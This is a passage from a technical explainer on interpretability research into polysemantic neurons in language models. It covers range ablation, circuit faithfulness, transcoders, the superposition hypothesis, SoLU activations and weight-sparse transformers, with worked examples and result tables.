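The ablation has made the rest of the signal about three times as strong without changing it directly. If that signal supports the correct token, the increase could hide the damage from losing the neuron. If it supports a wrong token, the neuron could seem to suppress that token. A single neuron rarely contributes this much to the stream, but a few neurons with very large activations might. To separate the rescaling from the loss of the neuron's own contribution, one can keep dividing by the standard deviation from the normal run.

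### Switching off part of a neuron's range

Ablating a polysemantic neuron removes all of its roles at once. More generally, Gong, Lai and Song (2025) found in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* that features with unrelated meanings can interfere with each other when they share neurons.

If a neuron's roles occupy different activation ranges, one could instead zero the activation only when it falls in one role's range. In the invented neuron, zeroing only values above 6 would remove the chess role and keep the recipe role.

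Haider and colleagues tested this idea on coordinates of the model's hidden state. For each class of text, such as sports news, they took the coordinates with the largest average absolute activation and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate's activations on that class. They then zeroed a coordinate only when its value was within $2.5\sigma$ of $\mu$, and compared this with always zeroing it. They did this to half of the coordinates in GPT-2 and BERT and to 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, so the experiment is very different from switching off a single neuron.

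The models had to sort news articles into four classes (AG News), short texts into six emotions (Emotions), or encyclopedia articles into 14 categories (DBPedia). The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and data | Targeted class, always zeroed | Targeted class, zeroed in range | Other classes, always zeroed | Other classes, zeroed in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
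| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Zeroing only the range hurt the targeted class about as much as full zeroing did and hurt the other classes less, though BERT's accuracy on the other classes didn't fall with either method. Range zeroing also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. When Haider and colleagues targeted the AG News classes, Llama's average loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.6 with full zeroing and 0.14 with range zeroing (converted from perplexity, the exponential of the loss). Full ablation did more damage when the coordinates were replaced with their Wikipedia means instead of zero, so mean ablation isn't always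 less harmful than zeroing.

Much of this follows from how the method works. If the targeted class's activations are normally distributed, the range covers almost 99% of them, so the range method and full zeroing have nearly the same effect on that class. For other text, the range method can't zero more activations than full zeroing does. How many it leaves unchanged depends on how much the classes overlap.

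In their abstract, Haider and colleagues describe this overlap as minimal. Their own measurements support this in some cases but not in others. They compared the activations for every pair of classes and sorted the comparisons by the amount of overlap:

| Model and data | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
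| Llama, DBPedia | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

The overlap can fairly be called "minimal" for BERT on DBPedia, but for Llama on Emotions, heavy overlap was far more common than slight overlap. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that partial overlap prevents their method from separating the classes completely.

Ranges this wide can be a problem even when classes are moderately separate. Suppose two classes have normally distributed activations with equal standard deviations and means two standard deviations apart. Their curves would look fairly distinct, but about 69% of the second class's activations would fall within the first class's range. The means would have to be five standard deviations apart for the ranges not to overlap.

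Less overlap doesn't guarantee less damage either. In layer 10 of GPT-2, with 20% of the coordinates selected, four of the six emotions showed more damage to the other classes from range zeroing than from full zeroing. Perhaps later layers are disrupted less by a coordinate that is always zero than by one that drops to zero only some of the time.

The experiment is also weak evidence about neurons with unrelated roles. Haider and colleagues call a coordinate polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the largest average absolute activation for more than one class. By this standard, over 60% of the selected coordinates in GPT-2 were shared between positive and negative film reviews. But a coordinate that is always large would qualify for both classes regardless of the text, and both classes are film reviews. A stronger test would use an MLP neuron whose roles clearly differ, such as neuron 111.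 One could zero it only in the range where it responds to "prime factors", then measure the loss on the words that follow that phrase and on the endings of German words that begin with "Schönhe".

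## Can behaviour be traced through neurons despite their mixed roles?

A model's choice between "is" and "are" rarely depends on a single neuron, so ablating neurons one at a time gives an incomplete picture of how the model chooses. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are small sets of units that together account for one behaviour. If neurons have mixed roles, circuits of neurons might need to be much larger than circuits of dictionary features. A 2024 comparison found that they were much larger, but a 2026 comparison found almost no difference in size.

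### Measuring a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced subject-verb agreement. They took pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars". Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation on the task's prompts and computed

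$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all units fixed. If $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every unit fixed and 3.3 when only the circuit works normally, the faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

A faithful circuit might leave out other units that perform the same function. Marks and colleagues therefore also fixed the circuit's units and let the rest of the model run. If $m$ then drops to 0.85, the rest of the model has a faithfulness of 0.1, so little of the behaviour remains without the circuit. They call the faithfulness of the rest completeness, although its ideal value is 0.

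Units fixed at their averages over the task's prompts still carry whatever the prompts have in common, for example that the text is English and that a verb comes next. This leaves the circuit to account only for what differs between the prompts, which is an easier test.

To find the circuit, one could swap each unit's activation for its value in the paired sentence and record how much $m$ changes. This requires a separate model run for every unit, so researchers estimate the change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of $m$ with respect to the unit. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations. They kept the units with the largest estimated effects.

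### The case for dictionary features

In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, circuits of about 100 nodes built from dictionary features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. In the published version of the paper, Marks and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B, where the corresponding numbers were about 500 and 50,000. They evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences contained different ones.

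The feature circuits relied partly on the error left over from the autoencoders, which never reconstruct a vector perfectly. Marks and colleagues allowed this error at each position to be a node. Each error node counts as one unit, although it is a whole vector with 512 coordinates in this Pythia model. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

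The word "neuron" also has a different meaning in this comparison. Marks and colleagues use it for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. They took both their autoencoders' inputs and the neurons they compared from the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so none of these were MLP neurons read just after the nonlinearity.

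Marks and colleagues also tested whether a circuit can help someone change the model. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On a balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. They traced a circuit of 67 features, read examples for each one, and ablated the 55 that they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy for profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

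They gave up on doing the same with neurons because essentially none of the neurons in the circuit were interpretable, and a traced circuit is of little use for this kind of editing if nobody can tell what its units do. Instead, they used labels from the balanced set to find the 55 neurons most involved in predicting gender, then ablated them. Accuracy for profession reached only 75.5%, and the answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

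### Replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder

Dictionary features have a problem of their own when a circuit passes through an MLP layer. Suppose that a feature with direction $d$ is present in the layer's input, and a later feature reads the layer's output with encoder weights $e$. A small increase in the first feature changes the input to the second by

$$\sum_j (e \cdot w^{\text{out}}_j)\;\sigma'(z_j)\;(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot d)$$

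times that increase. The sum runs over all the neurons $j$ in the layer, $w^{\text{in}}_j$ and $w^{\text{out}}_j$ are a neuron's input and output weights, and $\sigma'(z_j)$ is the slope of the nonlinearity at that neuron's current input. There are 3,072 such terms in a layer of GPT-2 small. A dictionary feature typically involves very many of these neurons, and all their slopes change from one text to the next.

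Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames have no effect in some other texts.

Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer whose units are sparsely active. It reads the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and tries to produce the same output:

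$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder has much the same form and activity penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from $x$ instead of reconstructing $x$.

When transcoders replace the MLP layers, an earlier feature can contribute directly to a later one at the same token. This contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its output vector with the later feature's encoder weights. If these vectors are (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1.5, −1), the dot product is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, so an activation of 3 contributes 6 and an activation of 1 contributes 2. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed by the weights.

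Dunefsky and colleagues used this to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small does without looking at the texts that activate it. The feature's strongest inputs included semicolons at the current token, and opening brackets, surnames and years at earlier ones. They guessed that the feature responds to the semicolon between two citations in brackets, and its top activating examples confirmed this.

They also compared transcoder features with neurons, using prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 37. They ranked the units in MLP layer 10 by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts, then set all but the top $k$ to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, because it raised the logits of all the years about equally. Without that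 feature, a handful of transcoder features gave most of the original model's performance, but the transcoder never quite reached that level. It took many more neurons to match the handful of features.

This comparison, unlike the one for agreement, appears to use neurons in the ordinary sense. But ranking them by variance may put neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron whose activation varies a lot would rank near the top even if it barely affects the year logits. Setting units to zero also suits the transcoder's ReLU features better than GPT-2's GeLU neurons.

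### Reading neurons after the nonlinearity

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work underrated neurons. They repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

Arora and colleagues read the neurons after the nonlinearity, before the second linear map. In the worked example near the beginning, a neuron with an activation of 2 added (2, 1, −2) to the residual stream. This neuron appears as one active unit after the nonlinearity but as three nonzero coordinates in the layer's output. In Llama, a single neuron's contribution is spread over 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons read after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, which removed most of the gap with autoencoder features.

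To close the rest of the gap, they replaced integrated gradients with an attribution method called RelP. For each input, RelP computes the gradient in a replacement model that treats the attention pattern, the normalisation divisor and the sigmoid factor inside SiLU as constants. This makes the attention and normalisation steps linear, but a gated neuron still multiplies two input-dependent factors. A neuron's score is the RelP gradient times the difference between the neuron's activations on the two paired sentences. RelP needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

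The gated neuron from earlier has a gate input of 2, another factor of −3, and an activation of 0.88 × 2 × (−3) = −5.3. With 0.88 held constant, the gradient for the gate input is 0.88 × (−3) = −2.64, which multiplied by 2 gives a contribution of −5.3. The gradient for the other factor is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which multiplied by −3 also gives −5.3. The two contributions add up to twice the activation, so RelP halves each one to make their sum equal the activation.

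Arora and colleagues used the replacement model only to choose the neurons, and measured faithfulness and completeness in the original model. They chose the circuits on 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and autoencoder features did no better in circuits of the same size. Neurons still outperformed output coordinates when the researchers chose them without paired sentences, and when they ablated units to zero instead of the mean. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons performed nearly as well as the autoencoders.

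Llama has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is a very small fraction, especially as a neuron counts as a separate node at each token position. The connections are less sparse. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

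### Do the two results conflict?

The findings on subject-verb agreement conflict much less than they seem to. Marks and colleagues found a large gap between features and output coordinates, and Arora and colleagues also found that output coordinates need far larger circuits. The result from Marks and colleagues is therefore mostly evidence about where in the model to take measurements, and it doesn't show that circuits of MLP neurons must be large.

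The figure of 200 neurons isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1,500, though, partly because the models differ. Testing a circuit of MLP neurons also fixes the values of only the other MLP neurons, so the attention layers keep working. The circuits of Marks and colleagues spanned attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so more of the behaviour had to pass through the chosen units.

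The result that favours transcoders is harder to reconcile. Ranking the neurons by attribution might close that gap too, but the gap could instead reflect a real difference between GPT-2 small and Llama, such as GPT-2 small's ungated layers. The benchmark of Arora and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it compares neurons with autoencoders trained on layer outputs, not with transcoders.

Results in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggest that transcoders would be a stronger alternative to neurons than autoencoders are. The paper describes a model built so that each MLP layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder's output vectors were closer to the true ones than those of an autoencoder trained on the layer's output, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher. The model was designed to have sparse neurons, so the advantage may be smaller in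 ordinary models.

The choice between neurons and transcoder features matters less, however, if the transcoder recovers the neurons themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise": each one's encoder and output directions line up with those of a single neuron, and its activations follow that neuron's. The remaining features don't match any one neuron, but a change to the training can turn them into combinations of a few neurons with little loss of accuracy. The paper acknowledges that raw neurons can give circuits as sparse and faithful as learned features, but only "in some settings".

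### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a chain of reasoning in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined value of the five highest logits. They had already excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many positions.

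They then picked 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The "state" group didn't change the top answer.

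The highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, acts through its negative activations. Scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions, which is good evidence that it helps the model get from the state to its capital. The roles of the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit are less clear, since the researchers selected the 23 partly because their descriptions fit.

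Even among the 23 neurons, some descriptions fit only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds mainly to words ending in "un". Such neurons may well contribute to the answer "Austin", but that would be hard to guess from the texts that activate them most.

### One role in the prompts, several in the corpus

A small invented circuit shows why sparse circuits are compatible with mixed neurons. Suppose that two neurons have these activations:

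| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 4 | 4 |
| Singular subject | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 6 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 6 |

Each neuron raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by half its activation, and the rest of the model raises the logit of "is" relative to "are" by 2. After a plural subject, the logit of "are" is higher by 4 − 2 = 2, and after a singular subject, the logit of "is" is higher by 2. If half the prompts have plural subjects, fixing both neurons at their average activation of 2 makes the two logits equal in every prompt. So $m$ is 2 in the full model and 0 with the neurons fixed, and a circuit of just these two neurons has a faithfulness of 1.

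The prompts contain no recipes and no base64, so the last two rows of the table don't affect this calculation. The faithfulness would be the same if both neurons responded only to plural subjects.

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the model uses 20 of them for each of 5,000 behaviours, each circuit takes up only 2% of the layer, yet the average neuron belongs to 100 circuits. Small circuits therefore show that the model can make a particular distinction without using most of the layer, but not how many other distinctions depend on the same neurons.

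Arora and colleagues found real neurons whose role in a task differs from their description. They gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on a digit of the answer. The AUC in this table compares a neuron's scores on sums with the given digit and on sums without it, and 0.5 is again chance level:

| Neuron | Description based on corpus text | When it contributes to addition | AUC |
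|---|---|---|---|
| 10,436 in layer 28, negative activations | Years such as 2017 or 1797, in text about US presidents or history | Sum ends in 7 | 0.990 |
| 8,034 in layer 24, positive activations | Historical text, notably about Lyndon B. Johnson | Tens digit of the sum is 6 | 0.882 |
| 10,677 in layer 21, negative activations | The word "and" before lists | Sum ends in 1 | 0.999 |

The first two neurons may each have a single role. In its examples, neuron 10,436 is active on "201" or "179" just before a final 7, so it could promote numbers that end in 7. Neuron 8,034 might respond to numbers in the sixties, which would fit Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. Neuron 10,677 is a better candidate for mixed roles, unless its description is wrong, because lists are much harder to connect to sums ending in 1.

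Neuron 936 in layer 30 affects the top logits in two different tasks. When the model adds numbers, the neuron's positive activations lower the combined logits of the top answers, especially when the sum ends in 1. Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the opposites of words like "big" in nine languages. In this task, the neuron's negative activations raise the top logits for English prompts, and its positive activations lower them for Russian ones. According to the automatic descriptions, the positive activations occur on phrases starting with "here are", and the negative ones on numerical patterns such as product codes. The neuron might have one general role that nobody has described, but neither description suggests its effects on sums and antonyms.

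For the same reason, we can't infer from the capitals experiment that neuron 8,079 only helps to name capitals. Switching it off permanently could damage the model's predictions on text unrelated to geography. To look for such side effects, one could trace circuits for hundreds of unrelated behaviours and count how many of those circuits include each neuron.

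## Why do neurons mix roles, and can training prevent it?

The best-known explanation for mixed neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that text has far more useful features than a layer has neurons, and that most features are absent from most tokens. If so, features can share neurons and seldom interfere with each other, and the occasional interference hurts the model's performance less than leaving features out would.

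Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with small networks trained to compress a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that $h$ has two coordinates and that three features, A, B and C, have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These point to the corners of a triangle, so the dot product of any two is −0.5, while each has a dot product of 1 with itself. With $b = 0$, the network recovers the following:

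| Features present | $h$ | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes back perfectly. Two together come back at half strength, and all three together disappear.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, sharing neurons gives an average squared error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. The network's best guess for C is then always $p$, which gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is 0.00015 with sharing and 0.0099 when ignoring C, about 65 times as much. If each is present half the time,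 sharing is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. Sharing has the lower error when $p$ is below $1/3$.

The advantage of sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, the two values of −0.5 in the first row would remain, giving a squared error of 0.5 whenever a single feature occurs. For rare features, the average error would be about $1.5p$, which is more than the error of roughly $p$ from ignoring C.

The trained networks behaved much like this calculation. Elhage and colleagues gave one network two dimensions to represent five features of differing importance. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. *Polysemanticity and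 Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same problem as a trade-off in which representing one feature leaves less of the limited number of dimensions for the others.

In a layer with thousands of neurons, the crowding is less severe than in two dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so features can outnumber neurons while any two interfere only slightly.

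ReLU neurons can share features too, even though their activations, unlike the coordinates of $h$, can't be negative. In the invented layer, HTML activated one neuron, file names activated the other, and base64 activated both. This arrangement works as long as no token counts as both HTML and a file name, because such a token would look the same as base64.

Features that never occur together are therefore especially easy to combine. If A, B and C exclude each other, only the first row of the table applies, and the error is zero even if each is present a third of the time. This could explain why the combinations look so odd. Korean text and HTTP requests rarely occur together, so one neuron can respond to both with little error, whereas features like "chess" and "board games" would often be active on the same token.

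The toy networks prove that superposition can arise in training. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, where nobody knows the features in advance and the features aren't independent of each other.

### A mixed neuron without superposition

A layer can have mixed neurons even when it represents no more features than it has neurons, as the example of two features in two neurons showed near the beginning. Arithmetic provides a more natural case. A layer that has to multiply two numbers can use

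$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximate the two squares with neurons that read $x+y$ and $x-y$. A neuron that reads $x+y$ is active when either number is large, so someone who varied one number at a time would find two roles. But the layer only has two numbers to represent. Computations like this may account for some mixed neurons, though probably not for one that responds to both Korean and HTTP requests.

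Bricken and colleagues give a more general reason for mixing, using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has four features, A to D. Exactly one is present at a time, all are equally common, and each is always followed by its own token. Without the neuron, the model can only give each token a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has a loss of 0 on that quarter of the text. On the other three quarters it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, each with probability 1/3, for a loss of $\ln 3$. The average is

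$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always knows which pair the next token belongs to and gives each of the two a probability of 1/2. The loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The mixed neuron is better, and its advantage grows with the number of features. With 100 equally common features and no neuron, the loss is 4.61. A neuron for one feature reduces it by only 0.06, while a neuron for any 50 of them reduces it by 0.69. But a dedicated neuron can be better when one feature is common enough. If A makes up half the text and the other three features a sixth each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.55, while one for A and B gives 0.61.

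The result also depends on the loss function. If we score the four-feature model by the squared error of its predicted probabilities, a neuron for A alone ties with a neuron for A and B. The first has an error of 2/3 on three quarters of the text and none on the rest, which averages 0.5. The second has an error of 0.5 everywhere. Language models train on the logarithmic loss, which favours mixing. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues note that they therefore avoid this pressure to mix.

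This kind of mixing differs from superposition because the rest of the model can't recover which feature is present. In the one-neuron model, nothing distinguishes A from B once the neuron has fired, whereas in the triangle the two coordinates together identify the feature. Shi and colleagues include recoverability in their definition of superposition.

The two explanations can also work together. If the model has a second on-off neuron that fires on A and C, then both neurons are on for A, only the first for B, only the second for C, and neither for D, so the model can predict every token. With two single-role neurons, one for A and one for B, the model could not distinguish C from D, and its loss would be 0.35.

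Bricken and colleagues arrived at this argument after trying to train models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out representing a feature by a combination of neurons, the individual neurons were not cleanly interpretable. They concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a toy calculation and experiments they describe only briefly, and it leaves open how far such changes can reduce mixing.

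### Mixing by accident

Some mixing may not benefit the model. Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that unrelated features can end up in the same neuron because of the network's random initial weights, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The basic setup is an autoencoder in which each input contains exactly one feature and a penalty discourages large activations in the hidden layer. Each feature starts with a small random weight for every hidden unit. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature has a single unit left, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

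For any two features, the chance that they start with their largest weights on the same one of $m$ units is $1/m$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training drives one of them away. If the signs differ, the unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other, which a ReLU at the output can tell apart. The pair then costs the network nothing, so training doesn't separate it. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so one would expect about

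$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

shared units. For 256 features, that is 64 if there are 256 units and still 4 if there are 4,096. Lecomte et al. found roughly these numbers in their experiments. They also found that noise in the activations can have a similar effect to the penalty.

This could happen in a gated Llama neuron, but a GPT-2 neuron's activation can't be strongly negative, so this version of the accident doesn't apply to it directly. The setup also never includes two features at once. If they did occur together, they would cancel, and the resulting errors would cause training to separate them, though only weakly if they rarely occurred together.

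Accidental mixing is hard to distinguish from superposition in a real model. Retraining from a new random start would probably change which features are paired by accident, but superposition may also combine features somewhat arbitrarily. Widening the layer should reduce accidental mixing if the number of features stays the same, but a larger language model probably represents more features too.

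Changing how neurons start out before training might reduce mixing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) tested starting neurons with negative biases, which keep them inactive unless their input is strong. The resulting neurons mixed roles about as little as those in the best model trained with a penalty on activations, and the loss was lower. A penalty that was too weak left more mixed neurons, and one that was too strong hurt performance.

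A penalty on activity gives cleaner neurons in these models but causes mixing in those of Lecomte et al. Both effects are possible because the penalty pushes each feature towards a single neuron. This makes neurons cleaner if features would otherwise spread over many of them, but two features can still end up on the same neuron.

### The SoLU experiment

The most thorough early attempt to train cleaner neurons in full-sized language models came from Elhage and colleagues in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced GeLU with a function they called SoLU:

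$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z) = z \odot \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

GeLU treats every neuron separately, whereas SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a softmax over all the neurons, so large values suppress small ones. For example, the softmax of (4, 1, 4, 1) is (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024). Multiplying this by the original values gives (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which almost eliminates the smaller values. GeLU would give (4, 0.84, 4, 0.84).

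It also weakens any feature that is spread over many neurons, which should encourage the model to give features their own neurons. But models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. To fix this, Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalisation step after SoLU, and this table shows what it does in a layer of eight neurons:

| Values before SoLU | After SoLU | After normalisation |
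|---|---|---|
| One 4, seven 0s | One 3.55, seven 0s | One 2.65, seven −0.38s |
| Four 2s, four 0s | Four 0.44s, four 0s | Four 1s, four −1s |

Both vectors start with a length of 4. SoLU shrinks the concentrated one to 3.55 and the spread-out one to 0.88, but normalisation brings both to 2.83. With normalisation, SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers (up to about 50 billion parameters) each performed as well as an ordinary model within 5% of their size. Normalisation therefore removed the performance loss, but it also removed part of the pressure against spreading features out.

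To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They picked 60 random neurons from each of the ten models. Some of the co-authors then examined each neuron for one to two minutes without knowing which model it came from. They typically read 20 snippets of text on which the neuron was highly active, and called it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

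In the models with up to 40 layers, researchers judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. This gap is too large and consistent to be chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of only five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU fell about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU accounted for only part of the gain.

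Some SoLU neurons looked very specific. One in the one-layer model seemed to fire precisely on base64, and it raised the logits of random-looking mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. Neuron 470 in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to base64 too, but also to code and URLs. In the larger SoLU models, three neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Another responded to numbers only when they counted people.

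But there were signs that SoLU was hiding other features. One neuron appeared to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand of its examples, taken from different activation levels before and after normalisation. After normalisation, unrelated examples were much more common at low activations, as one would expect if features spread across neurons passed through SoLU as small values and normalisation then amplified them. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, although the researchers had the same impression of others.

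Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, which shows only whether a neuron has one role when it is strongly active. They had hoped this would indicate whether the neuron has one role in general, but further experiments made that seem less likely, particularly for models designed to make strong activations clean. SoLU suppresses small activations, so it can improve the score without reducing the number of roles.

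The experiment is also indirect evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU made it harder to spread features over neurons and recovered when normalisation made it possible again. The researchers call this evidence circumstantial. Normalisation may also have helped for other reasons, since they originally added it to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier.

### Models with very few connections

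Another approach is to train models in which most weights are zero, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only about one in four activations nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over more neurons than it needs.

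The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Taking the averages over the whole training text makes this a stricter test than the one Marks and colleagues used.

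In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quote, single or double, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

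A small circuit can still contain neurons that mix roles, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether the parts they had identified meant the same thing throughout the training text. Some did exactly and others didn't, but the researchers don't say how many. The models were also trained only on Python, so nothing in their training would have led them to combine code with Korean or recipes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights in the MLP layers of one of these models and three others. They set a weight to zero, collected the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to identify such tokens. They then tested the best function on new text. The function passed if restoring the weight only on the tokens it identified undid at least 75% of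 the damage, and restoring it on all other tokens undid at most 25%. To exclude uninformative descriptions, they rejected functions that identified more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Weights that are zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model, trained on Python | About 99% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
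| Dense model trained on simple stories | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | None | 0.4% |

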